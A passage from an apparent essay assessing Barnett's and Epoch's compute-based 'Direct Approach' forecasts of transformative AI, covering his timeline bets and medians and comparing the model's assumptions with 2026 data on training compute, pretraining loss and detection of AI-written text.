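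These dates do not all refer to the same event. Barnett's post was mainly about reliable reasoning over long texts, while Epoch used the same calculation to forecast TAI itself. The program assumes TAI arrives in the year effective compute passes the requirement, with no time allowed for companies to adopt the technology or for governments to restrict it. The 2029 median is therefore best read as the year a sufficient training run becomes affordable.

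Barnett used a much more demanding definition for his personal forecasts. In *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an essay he published on Epoch's site in 2023, TAI arrives in the first year in which any of these happens:

- World output exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30%.
- World energy consumption exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30%.
- Fewer than one billion human beings remain alive.

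The second condition covers a transformation that does not show up in output statistics, and the third covers a catastrophe. An AI that can do a scientist's work would not meet any of the conditions until it had changed the physical economy or destroyed most of humanity. Barnett wrote in December 2022 that AI could be highly competent, general and dangerous well before it pushed growth above 30%.

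### The bet against short timelines

Barnett's first public position was that other people expected too much too soon. In April 2022 a LessWrong post put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 against this view. They listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would occur by the start of 2026, at even odds, or by the start of 2030, at 3 to 1 in their favour:

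- More than 80% on every subject in MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.
- A training run of more than 10^30 FLOP, or one using hardware that would cost $1 billion.
- More than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- More than 80% on the competition problems in APPS, a programming test.
- A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at about human speed.
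- A Tesla that drives itself with less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against their $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 version. Barnett thought he would more likely than not lose the second bet, but at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

He soon lost confidence in the first bet too. After a new model scored far higher than expected on MATH, he downloaded the problems and found that many were routine exercises. The previous record of 6.9%, which had made the test look hard, came from a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model. He conceded both bets on 16 March 2023, before they had been decided, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December.

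In a retrospective, Barnett criticised almost all of the milestones, though he still believed he had been right about the robot milestone. He noted that random guessing already scores 25% on MMLU, and that the spending milestone would be met within three and a half years if training compute kept doubling every six months.

A commenter argued that Barnett should now accept the forecast he had bet against and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett disagreed because he saw a large gap between AI doing well on tests and AI transforming the economy. Over the previous two years, his median date for AI that would "score very highly on college exams" had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that would radically transform the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047. The bet had been about test performance, so losing it was weaker evidence about when AI would transform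 the economy.

### Barnett's personal forecasts

The 2047 median dates from December 2022, when Barnett put the single most likely year at around 2035. ChatGPT and his own model were among his reasons for moving his forecast earlier. He had also underestimated how quickly companies might raise training budgets to between $10 billion and $100 billion, had thought more about AI speeding up AI research, and had seen almost everyone else moving towards earlier dates. He now thought regulation was more likely to cause a delay of 3 to 10 years than the roughly 20 he had previously expected. His median also allowed for unrelated catastrophes and for a 15% chance that his whole picture was wrong. Without these allowances, he would have bet weakly on TAI before 2039.

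By May 2023, Barnett's median date for TAI was 2045. The essay gave TAI an 18% chance of arriving before 2030, 34% before 2035, 47% before 2043 and 78% before 2100. Barnett centred the compute requirement on 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude. A reader objected that he was treating an upper bound as a complete forecast. Barnett replied in a comment that this distribution was his own, not the raw output of the Direct Approach.

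At the rates in Epoch's appendix, a training run of 10^32 FLOP becomes affordable around 2032. Most of the remaining 13 years must therefore come from delays Barnett expected outside training. He noted that most of the world's labour has a physical component and that there had been little impressive progress in general-purpose robots. He also expected regulation to cause substantial delays. He thought TAI would probably arrive within 15 years if there were no major delays or disasters.

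Barnett put the chance of TAI within four years at about 1%. He estimated that all the world's AI chips together could perform at most about 10^22 FLOP per second. If software as efficient as the human brain appeared overnight, needing 10^15 FLOP per second per worker, those chips could run about ten million AI workers, compared with a human workforce of around three billion. New chip factories take about three years to build, which limits how fast the stock of chips can grow.

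The argument limits how fast AI could replace human labour in general. It is weaker if a few million AI researchers could first find much more efficient software, which Barnett thought unlikely to matter so soon. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the 1% figure, since together they imply about a 17% chance that TAI arrives in the two and a half years between mid-2027 and the end of 2029. Barnett had raised the probability of TAI before 2030 after critics told him it was unrealistically low, which may be why the distribution peaks in 2029, 16 years before its median.

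His next known figures come from a 2025 podcast in which he debated Erdil. According to the AI-written *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett expected economic growth to pass 5% a year in 10 to 15 years and 30% a year in about 20. The second forecast again points to about 2045, so his median for the event he had used in 2023 had hardly changed despite two years of progress. He gave even human-level AI only a 70–80% chance of producing such growth.

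His case for the earlier milestone was that AI had succeeded at games, language and mathematics, in each case after researchers found a method that worked at scale. He thought only one or two major obstacles might remain. The main one was agency, the ability to carry out plans reliably, and he had seen AI systems get stuck in "dumb loops" while using a web browser. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own attempts. He expected, though he was not certain, that doing this on a much larger scale would solve the agency problem within years.

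Erdil expected the 5% milestone to take about 35 years. He thought each advance tends to reveal new obstacles, and saw no measurable trend in agency comparable to the one in mathematics. His median for automating all work that people can do remotely was about 2055, though Forethought's *Broad Timelines* attributes a date of 2045 to him. Besiroglu gave TIME no date of his own in 2024, but said that researchers at Epoch tended to expect slower progress than their model implied. The three men later founded the company Mechanize together, so their forecasts are easy to confuse.

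Barnett does not seem to have published a newer median. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks changes in prominent forecasts up to April 2026, and it includes Besiroglu and Erdil but not Barnett.

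## Checking the forecast against progress to the end of 2026

Neither Barnett nor Epoch appears to have published a retrospective on the Direct Approach. But Epoch's model started in 2023, so there are now three years of data to compare with its inputs.

### Spending, hardware and algorithms

In the middle of Epoch's revised range, the cost of the largest training run rises from $61 million in 2023 to about $1.6 billion in 2026. The writer Dror Poleg charts Epoch's later cost estimates in *The price of the frontier*. By July 2026 the most expensive run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, so spending had grown by about 100% a year. This was faster than the 34–91% Epoch first assumed but slower than the 146–246% it adopted in October 2023, so Epoch had raised its assumption too much. The tournament forecasters, who expected 6–11% a year, were much further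 off. At their rates, the largest run of 2026 would have cost less than $90 million.

Physical compute kept pace with the model until mid-2025. In the model, higher spending and cheaper hardware together multiply it by about 3.85 a year. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 25 times the total for GPT-4, which was released a little over two years earlier, so compute grew by a factor of about 4 a year. But a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, its training run was still the largest known, while the model's middle path reaches 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026. Companies rarely disclose these figures, so a larger run may have gone unnoticed.

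Some of the best models of 2026 used far less. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP. backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure covers all stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied there that McCandlish said only "most", so there could be larger exceptions, such as Claude Fable. Nesov also guessed that a run Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If so, runs will reach the size the Direct Approach model projected for 2026 about a year late.

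A shortage of chips does not explain the delay. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that a single site could already do more than 20 such runs a month. At that rate, a run of 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP would take three and a half months. Epoch's model assumes that developers put all the money they are willing to spend on training into one run, but they evidently used much of their compute for other things.

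The model's largest error was in algorithmic progress. It assumes that algorithms improve by about 84% a year, which makes them 6 times as efficient after three years. At the rate Epoch AI later measured, about 200% a year, they become 27 times as efficient. Epoch's original estimate, from an internal poll of its staff, was closer. Its range of 0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year includes the measured rate, which is 0.48 in the same units. In July 2023 Epoch replaced the poll with an estimate of 0.4 from computer vision, which would have been nearly right if the model had not cut it by a third.

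| | Epoch's model, 2026 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1.6 billion | hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Physical compute | 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 for the largest known run, under 10^26 for most Claude models |
| Gain from algorithms since 2023 | 6 times | 27 times |
| Effective compute | 9 × 10^27 FLOP | 3 × 10^27 to 1.4 × 10^28 |

The last row multiplies the two rows above it. The higher figure is for a training run the size of Grok 4's with 2026 algorithms, and the lower is for a Claude model just under McCandlish's limit. The forecast came close on effective compute because it overestimated the size of training runs and underestimated algorithmic progress by similar amounts.

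The bottom of Barnett's range, 10^30 FLOP, is about 70 times even the higher estimate for 2026, and the top, 10^35 FLOP, is about 7 million times that estimate. Epoch's correction for the upper bound lowers the bottom of the range to about 3.7 × 10^28 FLOP, which is about 2.7 times the estimate. With the corrected scaling law and a slowdown factor of 50, the requirement is 5 × 10^28 FLOP, less than four times the estimate. At the model's growth rate, effective compute would pass both lower figures during 2027 and 10^30 FLOP early in 2029.

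### Ability without lower loss

The Direct Approach covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict human text. Developers now add a long second stage of reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a program can check. Models also learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which lets them solve harder problems by using more computation at run time. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that companies mainly scaled up pretraining until 2023, and that reinforcement learning became "a new focus of scaling" in 2024.

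Neither improvement lowers the loss that Barnett's method uses. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a common measure of progress. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own losses, but objected that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Kaplan compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures for four OpenAI models:

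| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 have almost the same loss as GPT-4o but score far higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, while their scores rise from 130 to 140.

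OpenAI's losses also provide a check on the compute projection in Epoch's model. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and a later model reached about 0.76. At least 0.15 of GPT-4's loss was therefore reducible. In Epoch's model, effective compute grows about 200-fold in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If the Chinchilla exponent holds for OpenAI's test data, that growth should have removed more than half of the reducible loss, bringing the total to about 0.83 or lower. The loss did not fall that far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's graph and concluded that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. The estimate of effective compute for the largest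 runs is therefore of little use in explaining how OpenAI's main models improved in those years.

Models' abilities improved faster while their loss was nearly flat. Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen two to three times faster since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist noticed that this first speedup was confined to OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models had a similar one in late 2025. This may be because each company sped up when it began using reinforcement learning on a large scale. Anyone who tracked progress by the loss would have missed most of this acceleration.

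In 2026 the loss began to fall quickly again. Cotra, now at the evaluation organisation METR, examined OpenAI's figures with colleagues. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki associates a loss of about 0.76 with OpenAI's first groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

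This is some support for Barnett's view that loss carries information about ability. However, Pachocki found out what a model with a loss of 0.76 could do by training one, whereas the Direct Approach was supposed to predict this. OpenAI's figures can't be used to make that prediction, because the company measured them on its own code, not on scientific papers, and nobody has published the irreducible loss for that data. The philosopher Toby Ord has also raised the concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts.

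Loss may be a better guide to judgment than to benchmark scores. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that good judgment comes mostly from pretraining, except in fields where models get a lot of reinforcement learning. It estimates that pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If so, a method based on loss could be too pessimistic about proofs and programs, which a computer can check, and more accurate about choosing what to research.

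### Competent but still recognisable

Barnett's method also requires an estimate of how well people recognise a model's writing. Two studies from 2025 provide better evidence of this than the chat game Liu used, but their results conflict.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), had nearly 300 people hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and then say which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona, and 36% of the time without the persona. They chose GPT-4o, which had no persona, 21% of the time, about as often as ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

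The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success without changing its pretraining loss, so the loss alone can't determine how long a model passes for human. The 73% result is also a problem for the slowdown factor. A judge who only updates slowly should do no worse than chance, but these judges did worse because they mistook signs of a machine for signs of a person, as Sempere had suspected people might.

Researchers found the opposite with longer texts and more experienced readers. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer, in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), asked people to classify 300 nonfiction articles, half written by humans and half by GPT-4o, Claude or o1. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong on only one article, even though the researchers had paraphrased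 some of the AI articles or told the model to avoid the usual signs. People who rarely used language models did little better than guess.

These results allow a rough estimate of the slowdown factor. If five independent readers are each right 90% of the time, their majority will be wrong about 3 times in 300, so these readers were probably each right at least 90% of the time. For a 900-token article by a model with GPT-4's compute, 90% accuracy implies a slowdown of about 50 under the original scaling law and about 30 under the corrected one. The true value would be lower if the readers decided before the end of the article, and higher if chat training made the text less human than the pretraining loss implies. The calculation also assumes that the readers' errors are independent, which they would not be if the readers shared blind spots. Still, the estimate doesn't support a value as high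 as 290, the upper end of Epoch's staff poll, or the low compute requirement that goes with it.

Neither study tested 2026 models, but results from earlier reasoning models show that ability can improve without the writing becoming hard to recognise as AI-written. In Kaplan's comparison, o1 scores more than 15 points above GPT-4o, yet the experienced readers could identify its articles too. Barnett's upper bound allows for this. It left open routes that need less compute, and reinforcement learning turned out to be one of them.

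### Has the forecast event happened?

By December 2026, AI could do the long, reliable reasoning that Barnett's post was mainly about, at least in its best mathematical work. On 2 December, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem, which had been open for decades, is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

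Anthropic has not said how much compute that model took. If its effective compute was around 10^28 FLOP, as estimated above for the largest runs, even the bottom of Barnett's range for a paper of this kind was about 100 times too high. With a slowdown of 10, the method implies that such a model would pass for human over only 440 to 820 tokens, depending on the scaling law. One celebrated proof does not show how often the model succeeds, but the proof is correct whether or not an expert could tell that a machine wrote it.

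Epoch's model has a more demanding target, the automation of tasks such as scientific research, and AI has not reached it. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so 46% is not the share of all research that AI can do. The figure also leaves out work that takes much longer than four hours, such as writing a paper.

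The Redwood Research post, from early 2026, describes the unevenness in more detail. Its author gave AI agents two very large software projects with easily checked results, and the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research problem, they made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Models have improved since then, but Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), still see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. Writing a scientific paper involves both kinds of work, but the Direct Approach has a single threshold for the whole paper.

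The economic definitions are far from being met. World output has been growing by about 3% a year, while the forecasting tournament's definition requires 15% and Barnett's requires 30%. World energy use has not jumped by 30% either, and the human population is above eight billion.

Only a few of the forecasts can be judged yet. The first chart, from February 2023, gave a 12% chance that TAI already existed, which was plainly too high. Epoch's later versions gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2025. It did not arrive, but a 10% forecast implies that it usually wouldn't, so this is very weak evidence either way. In May 2023, Barnett estimated a 1% chance of TAI within four years. That period has about five months left, and TAI under his definition looks unlikely to arrive before it ends.

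It is too early to judge the medians, which run from 2029 to 2041 depending on the version, or Barnett's personal median of 2045. The 2029 date will also be hard to judge when it comes. By the estimates above, effective compute could pass the requirement in 2027 with a slowdown factor of 50 and the corrected scaling law, but with a slowdown of 10 the requirement is about 8,000 times higher. People could agree on how much compute developers used and still disagree about whether the forecast came true, unless someone measures how quickly experts recognise papers written by a model.
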